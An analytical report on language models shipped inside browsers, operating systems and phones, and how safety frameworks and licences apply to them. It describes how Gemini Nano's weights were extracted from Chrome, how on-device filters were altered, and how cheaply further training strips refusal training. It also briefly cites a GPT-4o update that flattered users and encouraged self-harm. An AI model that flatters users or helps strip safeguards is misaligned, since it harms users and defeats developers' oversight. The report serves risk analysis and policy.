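# Models shipped on devices: how safety frameworks, release policies and laws treat them

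## What a device-shipped model is and how it differs from an open-weight release

A device-shipped model is a language model that its developer installs on users' own machines, as part of a browser, an operating system or an app, instead of running it on a server. Google has offered Gemini Nano, a lightweight Gemini model, in its Chrome browser since 2024. Many desktop users noticed only in the spring of 2026, when they found a file of several gigabytes called weights.bin, which online rumours described as a virus or spyware. Kerns (2026), in *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy*, identified the file as Gemini Nano and printed Google's explanation that the model powers scam detection and some tools for web developers "without sending your data to the cloud". Google also said it had begun rolling out a setting for removing the model in February, though Kerns could not find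 it on his own Mac. Kerns (2026), in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*, reported that by August Google put the model's installed size at about 4 GB and the free space Chrome requires before downloading it at about 20 GB. If users delete the files by hand, Chrome can download them again unless they also turn off the setting.

Chrome downloads the model separately from the browser's installer, usually when a website or extension first calls one of Chrome's built-in AI functions, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). Chrome then tests the graphics chip and picks a larger variant (4 billion parameters in Google's example) or a smaller one (2 billion). On weak hardware it downloads nothing. The scam-detection feature can also trigger the download, which may be how the file reached people who had never asked for it. After that, Chrome checks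 for a new version every time it starts, downloads it whole and swaps it in while the browser runs. It deletes the model if the disk fills up or if a company's administrator disables the feature.

*On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* (Chen and Iyengar, 2025) describes Chrome as the widest-reaching deployment of Gemini Nano and puts the combined reach of Chrome, Chromebooks and Pixel watches at hundreds of millions of devices.

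### Weights, hosting and licences

As its name indicates, the Chrome file holds a model's weights. A language model consists mostly of these weights (also called parameters), a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. A program combines the numbers with the user's words to work out what comes next. Four billion weights take up 4 GB at one byte each, or 2 GB at half a byte each, a common compression for phones and laptops. Anyone with the weights and a program that can read them can run the model offline, as often as they like, without needing anything more from the company that made it. They can also train it further, which changes how it behaves, including which requests it refuses.

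With a hosted model, users never receive the model's weights. Their requests go to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, which send back the answers. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can filter requests and answers, keep logs and ban accounts. These protections are called server-side safeguards. The developer can also replace the model overnight without anyone's permission.

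With an open-weight model, by contrast, the developer deliberately publishes the weights for anyone to download. ("Open-weight" implies less than "open source", which European Union law defines in its own way.) The licence determines what people may do with the weights. Google (2026) offers Gemma 4, its current family of open models, under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use, alter and pass on the model, including for profit. A proprietary licence typically grants only the right to use a product as it comes.

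A device-shipped model's weights sit on the user's disk, as an open-weight model's would, but the developer has offered a product rather than the weights themselves. In its guide *The Prompt API* (2025), Google tells web developers to acknowledge its policy on prohibited uses before they send requests to Gemini Nano. Terms like these give a company a claim against someone who breaks them, if it learns who did, but they don't change what the model can do. People have already extracted Gemini Nano's weights, which means they copied them out of the product so that they run without it.

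### Four channels

The usual vocabulary does not fit device-shipped models well. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, which debates about open models tend to conflate. Release is the decision to make a component, such as the weights, available, and to whom. Access is what people need in practice to use it: hardware, a usable interface, documentation. Anyone may download Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, but by the paper's figures, running it takes at least eight specialised chips that together cost about $200,000. Gemini Nano in Chrome is nearly the reverse. Google has not published the weights as a download, yet the model runs on ordinary laptops whose owners may not know it is there.

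The table lists four ways a model can reach people. In a gated download, the developer gives the weights only to recipients who have applied for them or accepted its conditions.

| Channel | Who obtains the weights | Terms | Can the developer filter or monitor requests? | Can the developer update or withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Nobody beyond the developer and any cloud company that runs the model for it | Terms of service for sending requests; no right to the weights | Yes, every request passes through the servers | Yes, for all users at once |
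| Device-shipped | Every user whose machine meets the requirements, often without asking | Usually a proprietary licence to use the product | Filters can run on the device; the developer sees no requests if they stay there | Yes, through product updates, while the copy stays in the product and the machine goes online; extracted copies are out of reach |
| Gated download | Recipients who apply or accept conditions | A licence or contract, often with limits on use | No, once recipients run the model themselves | It can refuse new recipients; copies already handed over remain |
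| Open-weight | Anyone | A public licence, permissive or restrictive | No, once users run the model themselves | It can publish a newer version or take down its own download page; existing copies remain |

In the monitoring column, the device-shipped row is much like the two rows below it. Solaiman and colleagues describe locally hosted models as less monitorable or not monitorable at all, and note in passing that powerful models on devices are hard to monitor. They also report the two usual reasons for keeping weights closed: nobody can monitor a model once its weights are downloadable, and the developer loses the ability to intervene or revoke access. The first reason applies to device-shipped models. The second applies only in part, because Chrome can replace or delete its own copy of Gemini Nano on any machine where that copy is still in place. Much of the disagreement over how to classify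 such models is about how much this remaining control should count.

Microsoft builds a language model, Phi Silica, into Windows. In an undated transparency note, it promises that no prompts or outputs go to Microsoft or any third party while the model runs. App developers set the content filters, which cover violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Microsoft concedes that filters reduce the risk of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse) but don't remove it. In the same note, it calls abuse monitoring "essential", since a larger user base makes harmful use more likely. If Microsoft never sees a prompt, it cannot do that monitoring itself, so the job falls to the app developers, whom it also tells not to log prompts without the user's informed consent.

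### What Google, Microsoft, Apple and Samsung ship

Someone who extracts a shipped model from a device gains little if a closely related model is already free to download as open weights. If no such model has been released, the copies on customers' devices may be the only ones outside the company.

Google comes closest to shipping a model that it also gives away. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026), published on 2 April, says that the Gemma 4 models are the foundation for the next generation of Gemini Nano, due on Android devices "later this year", and that code written for Gemma 4 will work on it unchanged. The announcement does not say this of the current Gemini Nano, which is usually reported to be built on Gemma 4. Google adds its own performance optimisations, so the shipped weights may not be identical to the public ones. *Google previews Gemini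 Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (9to5Google, 2026) reports that the next generation comes in a Fast version derived from a small Gemma 4 model called E2B and a Full version derived from the larger E4B. It also reports that the generation then on sale, on Google's Pixel 10 and Samsung's Galaxy S26, was the earlier nano-v3.

Gemini Nano 4 on Android has an open-weight parent, which Google published before the product reached customers, but it is unclear whether the model Chrome installs has one too. Chou and Chang write about Android and do not mention the browser, and Google's two guides for Chrome developers use the name Gemini Nano without identifying a Gemma parent. Chrome may well follow Android, since Google makes both and uses the Gemini Nano name on both, but this is an inference.

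Microsoft is more explicit about where its model came from. *Phi Silica, small but mighty on-device SLM* (2024) describes Phi Silica as a derivative of Phi-3.5-mini, one of the Phi models Microsoft has published with open weights. Microsoft developed Phi Silica for Windows 11 and ships it inside the operating system on Copilot+ PCs, which have a dedicated chip for neural networks. The publication gives no parameter count, but VentureBeat reported 3.3 billion before the first Copilot+ PCs went on sale.

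Microsoft also compressed the shipped model, reducing most of its weights to 4 bits each. In Microsoft's own before-and-after tests of this kind of weight compression, the score on a set of college computer science questions fell from 57% to 48%, while the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning barely changed (80.5% to 79.8%). Someone who wanted a capable small model for their own purposes would probably do better with the uncompressed version of the related open-weight model than with the copy in Windows.

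It is less clear which model later versions of Phi Silica derive from. In an article on the newer Phi-4 reasoning models, which Microsoft also released with open weights, The Decoder described Phi Silica as a variant in the same line. In a support article on the version for Windows 11 26H1, Microsoft calls it only a small language model that the company developed. Phi Silica now also runs, with the same weights, on ordinary Windows PCs that have a suitable Nvidia graphics chip. Users can remove it in the settings on those PCs, whereas the system manages it on Copilot+ PCs.

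In June 2026 Apple introduced its third generation of foundation models, two of which run on devices. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced, for the most capable Apple hardware, has 20 billion, of which it uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time. The device keeps the whole larger model in flash storage and loads the parts it needs for each request into working memory. This matters for extraction because the stored file contains all the weights, not only those in use. The models arrived with Apple's autumn operating systems, and *iOS 27 now available* (Hall, 2026) dates the iPhone release to 14 September. According to Apple's support pages, the device downloads the new models and removes the older ones during an update. App developers have had direct access to the on-device model since Apple (2025) opened a programming framework for it, much as web developers have direct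 access to Gemini Nano.

Apple names no open-weight version of either model and does not discuss publishing one. It says only that it built the family "in collaboration with Google". *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Apple distilled the models from unspecified Gemini models, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. If that is right, the larger model is probably one that Google keeps on its servers, and there is no public counterpart to compare the shipped one with. Apple's silence is only weak evidence that no open-weight version exists, but from what Apple has published, the largest model in this inventory has no known open-weight version or related open-weight model.

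Samsung documents its on-device models the least. In a summary of its training data dated 1 January 2026, Samsung (2026) states that its own generative AI serves on-device functions such as translation and text summaries, and that it trained on roughly 1 trillion data points. The summary does not give a model name or size. Just over a year earlier, Samsung (2024) had presented Gauss2, a proprietary family that includes a Compact model meant for devices. It gave no parameter count then either, and at that point it only planned to put the family into products. The best hint of what is on the phones is an entry in a third-party database of Android system apps. Bayton's *Samsung Language Core* lists a Samsung component by that name on Galaxy S and Z phones, with an app size of up to about 3.2 GB. That is large enough to hold a language model, but whether it holds Gauss2 is a guess. Samsung does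 not name a related open-weight model for any of these.

The Galaxy S26 also carries Google's Gemini Nano. Google made the weights and Samsung sells the phone, so it is not obvious which company has released them.

The first question is whether installing a model on customers' machines counts as releasing its weights. Several laws and developers' safety frameworks (their published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them) attach duties to release, and many of these texts were written with servers or public downloads in mind. The second question is what a developer may ship if installation does count as release, or if it carries the same risk either way. This second question has made little practical difference to companies so far. Apple still sends its most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and multi-step tasks with tools, to a model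 on servers. But it has also found a way to put 20 billion parameters on a consumer device, and at some level of ability a developer would have to decide that a model should not leave the server.

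## What control a developer keeps after shipping the weights

A developer can control a model by keeping its weights secret, updating it, setting licence terms, running filters and training it to refuse some requests. Installing the weights on customers' machines weakens all of these controls, but to different degrees and against different people. If none of them survived, shipping a model would have the same effect as releasing its weights publicly.

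### Secrecy of the weights

Copies of Gemini Nano have been public since 2024. That year, wave-on-discord posted a 1.78 GB weights file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as *gemini-nano*. In the accompanying note, *gemini nano extracted from chrome*, the uploader wrote that the copy loads outside the browser. They first took it for a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, then noticed that it had some instruction training. They could not work out what a separate adapter was for. Google has since explained that some Chrome functions, such as proofreading, specialise the base model by adding a small extra set of weights, which is probably what the adapter was. So the uploader had the general-purpose part, which is what an outsider would want, but perhaps not everything that makes the product work.

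Other users converted the file to common formats. One of these conversions, *Gemini Nano from Chrome Canary 128.0.6557.0*, is in the format of PyTorch, a widely used library for training and running models. Its maker built it from another user's conversion. Canary is the experimental edition of Chrome, so the weights probably became public before most Chrome users had the model. The model these people obtained was small, in a file less than half the size of the one Chrome installs today.

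No one seems to have publicly reported extracting Microsoft's Phi Silica. That may reflect a lack of motive more than good protection, since Microsoft had already published the model Phi Silica is derived from. Apple's language model also seems to have stayed secret. According to an article from RSA Conference, which runs security industry events, apps can reach the model only through operating system functions, and neither users nor apps are known to have direct access to readable weights.

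Apple's systems also contain hundreds of smaller models for jobs like sorting text messages and predicting when a battery will finish charging. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple system images and two devices, one of them virtual. Of these files, 368 stored their weights unencrypted. That count may be slightly too high, because 43 of the 281 raw weight files passed the readability test only on samples in which every number was the same. The researchers also made working copies of 155 compiled models that standard tools could not open. They reported a crash and two leaks of internal labels and file paths to Apple, which answered that none of the three crossed a security boundary. They did not report the readable weights, so Apple's answer doesn't show whether it considers those weights secret.

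App developers have a worse record. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps and found that 41% of those with on-device machine learning did nothing to protect their models. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites the same research as finding that 66% of the protected models could still be extracted. If both percentages apply to the same set of apps, about four in five had models that an outsider could take. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes a later project that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps, and an automated tool that let outsiders use the models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Most of these models were probably small classifiers, as few phones could run a language model at the time. The figures reflect the habits of ordinary app developers and can't be applied to a large company's flagship model.

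A developer could keep more control by tying a model to particular secure hardware, or by keeping some of its layers on a server and sending only the rest to the device. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) discuss both options in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, and expect hardware locking to help only in niche applications. Splitting a language model slows it down, because the device and server have to exchange data for every piece of text it produces, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. A split model also can't work offline, and offline use is one of the main reasons to put a model on a device.

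### Updates and removal

Google keeps considerable control over the copies of its model inside Chrome. Chrome updates the model and checks daily for new versions of the small add-on weights. It also deletes the model when the machine or its user has failed eligibility criteria for 30 days. Google warns developers that this can happen in the middle of a session, while the model is answering a request.

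Google built this system to save disk space and keep the product current, and its guide doesn't mention dangerous capabilities. But Google could presumably also use it to recall a model. If Google learned that a version of Gemini Nano was good at something harmful, it could send out a retrained replacement, and every online machine with the model would begin downloading the replacement the next time Chrome started.

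According to Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, a reporter who deleted the weights by hand in May 2026 found them back several minutes later. Google told Kerns that Chrome stops downloading and updating the model once a user turns it off through Google's removal setting. The setting also removes the model, so people who opt out are not left with an old version that nobody maintains.

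Microsoft delivers new versions of Phi Silica automatically through Windows Update, but only to PCs that already have the latest cumulative update for Windows, so other PCs keep their old model. Agyemang and colleagues explain that some of Apple's models sit in a sealed part of the operating system and change only when the whole system does, while others download separately. They also found five older models in iOS 12.5.8, which runs on iPhones that Apple stopped moving to new major versions long ago. Developers become less able to replace the models on a device as they stop supporting it.

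Chrome cannot update or delete an extracted copy of Gemini Nano, because it manages only the files in its own folder. The program that runs the copy does not need to contact Google either. Nothing Google has done to Gemini Nano since the summer of 2024 has changed the file on Hugging Face, which was still listed five months after it was uploaded.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Google can replace Gemini Nano for people who simply use Chrome, though a little more slowly than a hosted model, but it cannot replace a copy that someone has taken. Updates are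 therefore a good remedy for faults that hurt the user, such as bad advice, because the user doesn't want to keep the faulty version. They help much less against deliberate misuse, because a person who wants the dangerous version can copy it before the update arrives or keep the machine offline.

### Licence terms

Someone posted the PyTorch conversion of Gemini Nano while noting that its licence was unknown. Agyemang and colleagues, at a university laboratory in Ghana, had working copies of Apple's models but chose not to share them, saying the weights are Apple's intellectual property. They published their analyses and descriptions of the files instead.

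Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the expectation that legal terms restrain people who can be identified and have an employer. A company that built a product on extracted Gemini Nano weights, or a cloud service that offered the extracted model to its customers, would risk a lawsuit, whereas the Apache licence lets both use Google's open Gemma 4 models freely. A proprietary licence therefore rules out many of the things people do with open-weight models, most of them harmless. It does little to deter someone planning a crime, who already risks more serious legal consequences than those for breach of contract or copyright infringement.

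A developer has to find the copies before it can act, even against the people it could deter. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently, and methods that reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights alone. They suggest these tools could help enforce licences, but note that sites hosting large numbers of models struggle to spot the ones that break their rules. None of this works on a copy that stays on a private disk. Google may never have tried to remove the 2024 copies. If so, we can learn little from their survival about how well enforcement would work for a company that did try.

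### Filters that run on the device

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that checks requests before they reach the main model, or answers before they reach the user. The main model works without it, so Casper and colleagues call filters valuable to publish alongside open weights but trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Someone who copies only the weights out of a product does not get the filter.

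A filter can work better inside the product. The RSA Conference article reports that Apple appears to use two protective filters around its language model, at least one of which checks input. Every app has to go through the operating system, so an app developer can't simply skip the filters. BlueFalconHD appears to have decrypted some of the related safety files (*Decrypted Generative Model Safety Files for Apple Intelligence*), though these are not the model's weights.

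How well a filter resists tampering depends on who controls the device. In *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, who work at the company Skyld AI, extracted the model that an Android service uses to detect sensitive images on the phone. They then altered it so that the detection no longer worked. On a virtual iPhone, Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in the weights of a model that predicts whom the user will contact or what they will do next. This reversed the model's output on seven of eight test inputs, and the researchers observed no check that would have caught the change. But they had first removed Apple's restrictions on that device. On an ordinary iPhone, no one can write to the sealed part of the system where such models are stored.

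Personal computers restrict access to files less than phones do. An Engadget reporter found the weights for Gemini Nano, the model Chrome installs, in a hidden folder on a Mac and deleted them without having to bypass any security. A filter that Google stored beside those weights would probably be less protected than one that Apple built into a phone.

### Refusals and further training

Refusals, by contrast, are built into the weights, so every copy includes them. They are also easy to remove because of how developers add them.

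A model picks up most of what it knows in pretraining, when it learns to predict a very large amount of text. It learns to refuse afterwards, from far less material. The developer shows it harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts the weights until it responds in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports the view that this later training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. Someone who wants the abilities back can train the model a little more on examples in which it complies, which weakens its habit of refusing. They don't have to teach it chemistry or programming, because it still has that knowledge.

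Casper and colleagues report that researchers have consistently undone the best safety training within dozens of training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. The same holds for unlearning, an attempt to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. Some researchers claim their defences withstand training on thousands of examples, but the best held for only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them. Even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Thousands of open-weight text models retrained to drop their safeguards are already in circulation.

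Further training can disable a safeguard even when nobody intends it to. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger defences, disrupts a model's internal processing when a dangerous topic comes up. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that it quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text.

For a model shipped on devices, all this requires an extracted copy in a format that training software can handle. The PyTorch conversion of Gemini Nano is a step toward such a copy, although its page doesn't mention retraining. A developer that ships weights would be unwise to count refusals as a safeguard against anyone who can extract the weights. The same reasoning underlies worst-case testing, in which the developer removes the refusals before measuring what the model can do.

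### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering the pretraining data. If this works, the model has no such knowledge to reveal, even if its refusals fail. The knowledge is missing from every copy, and nobody can restore it by deleting a file, as they might to remove a filter on the device.

*Deep Ignorance* is the most substantial public test of this idea. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (somewhat more than Gemini Nano), on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). Before training, they flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list typical of writing on biological threats. In the strict version, they removed all flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main training phase. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents for the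 last phase, and those classified as harmless were restored. This two-stage filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The researchers tested the models with exam questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the standard set right, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a harder format that hides the options. On the harder format, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

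O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens of papers on the excluded subjects. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much training as defences added after pretraining could withstand. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which a determined hobbyist could probably rent. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands. They are more hopeful that good training material will be scarce. The research dataset they used, together with its exam questions, reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and a hazardous one may be even harder to assemble.

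The larger weakness is that a model can still use information filtered out of its training data if someone supplies it. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, they answered well. Someone running their own copy can supply documents in the same way or connect the model to a search tool. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the supplied text, but further training undid that protection, and no combination of defences tested held against someone who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

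How much this matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search tool good enough to find the hazardous text could read it without the model's help. On the other hand, experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues suspect that models may be similar, with those that lack knowledge of a subject making poorer use of the same texts. They know of no direct test of this on large models.

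Later work has tried to remove more of the unwanted knowledge, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Ordinary training on unfiltered text would have matched the medical ability of their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and did not get noticeably worse at other subjects.

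A factor of 7,000 sounds prohibitive, but it measures how hard it is to learn medicine from text with the medicine taken out. An attacker has medical text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much of it an attacker needs. They trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters after discarding the most medical fifth of the data. Every fifty steps they also added one step that pushed the model to get worse at predicting some of the discarded documents. Then they counted the tokens of medical articles it took before each model predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model does:

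| Method, at about 1 billion parameters | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20, compared with 3 in the smallest model Glarou and Jaggi tried, so the method may improve further with size. But the attacker still needed only 2.09 million tokens, which is perhaps a few hundred journal articles and about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi themselves call these budgets small.

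They are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. One tested whether a model could predict medical prose as well as an unfiltered model, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer exam questions about pathogens. The models and subjects differed too. It would be a mistake to quote either number as the amount of training needed to restore dangerous knowledge to a shipped model, because nobody knows that amount.

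Filtering also depends on identifying the documents to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a training method that copes with imperfect labels by concentrating the unwanted knowledge in particular parameters, which the developer can delete afterwards. The paper reports that related methods worked even when the labels caught only half of the harmful samples. Casper and colleagues describe filtering's record as mixed. It has worked for whole fields of science but not for tendencies such as toxic language, and one implementation on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering out hacking knowledge is an open problem because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

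Still, a device-shipped model seems a better candidate for filtering than a general assistant, because a model built to summarise messages and detect scams doesn't need knowledge of virology.

### Whether one copy is enough

Extracting the weights takes some skill, but only one person has to do it. Once that person posts the file, everyone else can download it as they would an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall it. The copies run without the developer's filters and never receive updates, and retraining them to remove the refusals is inexpensive. Casper and colleagues do not count hardware-locked or split models as open-weight releases in the traditional sense, because users cannot run the full model independently. By that reasoning, Gemini Nano has been an open-weight model since 2024, when people ran it independently.

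The argument is most convincing for misuse in which one capable group could do enormous harm, such as developing a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Such a group can extract the weights itself without waiting for anyone to post them, and a licence won't stop it. For these dangers, a developer should treat shipping a model on devices as releasing its weights. After that, only gaps in what the model learned are likely to help, and only for a limited time.

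The opposing argument is about how many people misuse a model, and it has some force. Hardly any of Chrome's users will ever go looking for its weights. The PyTorch conversion of Gemini Nano had five downloads in the month its page records, against more than 3 million for gpt-oss-120b. Licences keep the extracted model out of commercial products, and updates keep the installed copies current. This matters for misuse whose harm grows with the number of people who find it easy, like fraud, harassment and fake sexual images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Openly shared, freely modifiable weights presumably helped that happen, and a proprietary model that circulated only in illicit copies would probably have spread more slowly. (Neither argument covers a person who misuses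 the model where it is, through the product itself.)

But the five downloads are weaker evidence than they look. The 2024 Gemini Nano was a small model, and people could legally get other small models for free, with documentation, so few had a reason to want an extracted copy. If a company shipped a model that was clearly better than any open one, many more people would want a copy, and the difficulty of extraction would deter them only until somebody posted a working conversion.

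## What developers' safety frameworks say about models on devices

Developers' safety frameworks mostly don't address models shipped on devices, though they should if shipping a model this way amounts to releasing its weights, at least for the worst dangers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contain detailed rules for testing and protecting models, but those rules don't mention phones, laptops or browsers. Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is about on-device AI from its first line, but it sets no limits on dangerous capabilities.

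METR, which first proposed such frameworks, dates the idea to 2023 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its comparison of developers' policies. It counts twelve developers with a published policy and says the policies are meant to keep the risks of "state-of-the-art" models acceptable, but models that fit on a phone are rarely state of the art.

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. They also promised to name the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and to hold a model back altogether if no safeguard can keep the risk below them. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Samsung. Apple is not on the list, so the commitments don't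 show what risks it tests for.

These commitments cover only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. None of the device-shipped models described so far comes close to that level. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can therefore meet the commitments without examining any model on a device, though their own frameworks may require more.

| Text | Does it mention devices? | Which models does it reach? | Security of weights | Publishing weights |
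|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Republic of Korea governments, 21 May 2024 | No | Frontier models only | "Robust security controls" for unreleased weights | No rule |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Not in its rules on testing, safeguards and release | Frontier models; Google "may" screen others | A recommended security level for each critical threshold | Acceptable if Google judges that the benefits outweigh the risks |
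| Anthropic, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Not in its main text | Every publicly deployed model, and some internal ones | Protection against theft, rising with capability | No rule in its main text |
| Samsung, no date or version number | Yes, throughout | Every AI model | No rule on theft | No rule |

Signatories to the commitments agree to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", a phrase that fits models shipped on devices badly. Gemini Nano's weights are proprietary, but it is hard to say whether they are unreleased. If installing them in Chrome counts as release, the promise doesn't cover them. Otherwise, if the promise were applied to a small model, Google would have to protect a file that it has put on a very large number of other people's disks.

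### Whether anyone has to test a small model

Google DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels. A model reaches one when, without safeguards, it could add substantially to the risk of some severe harm. For example, a model reaches the level for weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The April version added lower levels, called tracked capability levels. The one for weapons concerns attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe.

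Before Google first offers a new frontier model to outsiders, it normally runs a full assessment against these levels, though it may skip this for low-risk cases, such as release to a handful of trusted testers. For later versions, it starts with a simpler check of the model's origin, size, input and output types, and scores on general benchmarks. It then runs a full assessment if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine Google's earlier reasons for calling the risk acceptable.

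Gemini Nano doesn't seem to qualify for any of this automatically, because *Frontier safety*, the Google DeepMind web page that introduces the framework, uses the term "frontier models" only for the company's most powerful models. But Google writes in the framework that it "may" also apply the lighter check to models that are not on the frontier, to find out whether they need a full assessment, and these could include Gemini Nano.

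The framework can apply to a small model, but it doesn't require Google to check one. Google gives no size or benchmark score at which the check becomes compulsory, and it doesn't list distribution on devices as a reason for one. For a device model, the most useful item in the check is probably where the model came from, because a small model distilled from a much larger one can have abilities that its size wouldn't suggest.

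If a model reaches none of the levels, Google considers it acceptable to deploy, whether on a server, in a browser or as a public download. This is reasonable if the tests measure what outsiders could do with the weights, and to some extent they do. Google assesses what a model could contribute to harm without its safeguards, and tries to test it with the tools and computing power that other people would probably give it. The framework doesn't explicitly include further training on harmful material, which anyone with an extracted copy could attempt, although the words "other augmentations" may be meant to cover it.

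### Security rules written for a data centre

If a small model did reach a critical level for misuse, Google would ask for both adequate security for the weights and safeguards that reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before deployment.

Google DeepMind recommends what it calls security level 2+ for risks from weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. This level starts from the second level of a scale by the research institute RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminals, such as background checks on staff, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. For models that greatly speed up or automate AI research, it recommends levels 3 and 4. All these measures protect a company's staff, buildings and network, so they don't protect a copy of the model on a customer's laptop.

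Google also argues that level 2+ is enough for weapons because the people who would gain most from a model's help have modest resources and are unlikely to manage a theft that takes the skills of an organised criminal group. This makes sense for a data centre but not for a browser. Nobody had to break into Google to extract Gemini Nano, and shipping a model makes it much easier for people with modest resources to get the weights.

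The safeguards against misuse do slightly better. Google's examples include safety training, usage monitoring, account moderation, user verification, fixes for jailbreaks, and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). Safety training comes with the weights, though it is easy to undo. Fixes and bug bounties still help with copies that stay in the product. Monitoring, moderation and verification need a connection to Google, or at least an account. Google also considers how widely it deploys a model, and Chrome is one of the largest public deployments possible. Google reasons that small private deployments may carry much less risk than large public ones.

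Such a model can also pass with weaker security if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if Google judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The second exception suits Gemma, which Google publishes so that people can study it, adapt it and build on it. Gemini Nano is a poor fit because a proprietary model offers the public few of those benefits and carries many of the same risks once someone has extracted it. To use this exception for a model shipped on devices, Google would have to count the product's benefits instead, such as privacy and offline use, and the wording doesn't obviously allow that.

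Google could also argue that putting a model in Chrome is an ordinary deployment, and that the security levels apply only to the copies it keeps for itself. The rules don't exclude this reading, but it would defeat their purpose. Google says it guards weights because people who obtain or alter them may be able to remove the safeguards.

The framework is weaker still at the tracked level for weapons, because Google recommends no security level for it. Google only has to find the security adequate, or judge that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. A small model would presumably reach this lower level first.

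### Safeguards that stay with the developer

Anthropic's safety reporting covers less capable models than Google's does. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all of its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. If it put a small Claude model on laptops, the model would belong in the next report, however weak it was. The treatment might be brief, because Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a short separate section on misalignment risk from models other than Mythos 5 and a model called "Model 2".

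The lowest weapons threshold in Anthropic's policy covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical education make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using its products or by stealing weights. For new kinds of weapons, the argument must also cover well-funded teams, which Anthropic expects to require security at roughly RAND's fourth level.

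"Theft" is an odd word for copying a file from one's own computer, but the policy also refers to "unauthorized access to or modification of models", which describes extraction quite well. A developer that had shipped such a model to millions of laptops would struggle to make the argument under either wording. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and since February 2026 Anthropic has declined to promise that it will follow them whatever its competitors do. Its own plan for the lowest weapons threshold is to maintain or improve a set of protections it calls ASL-3.

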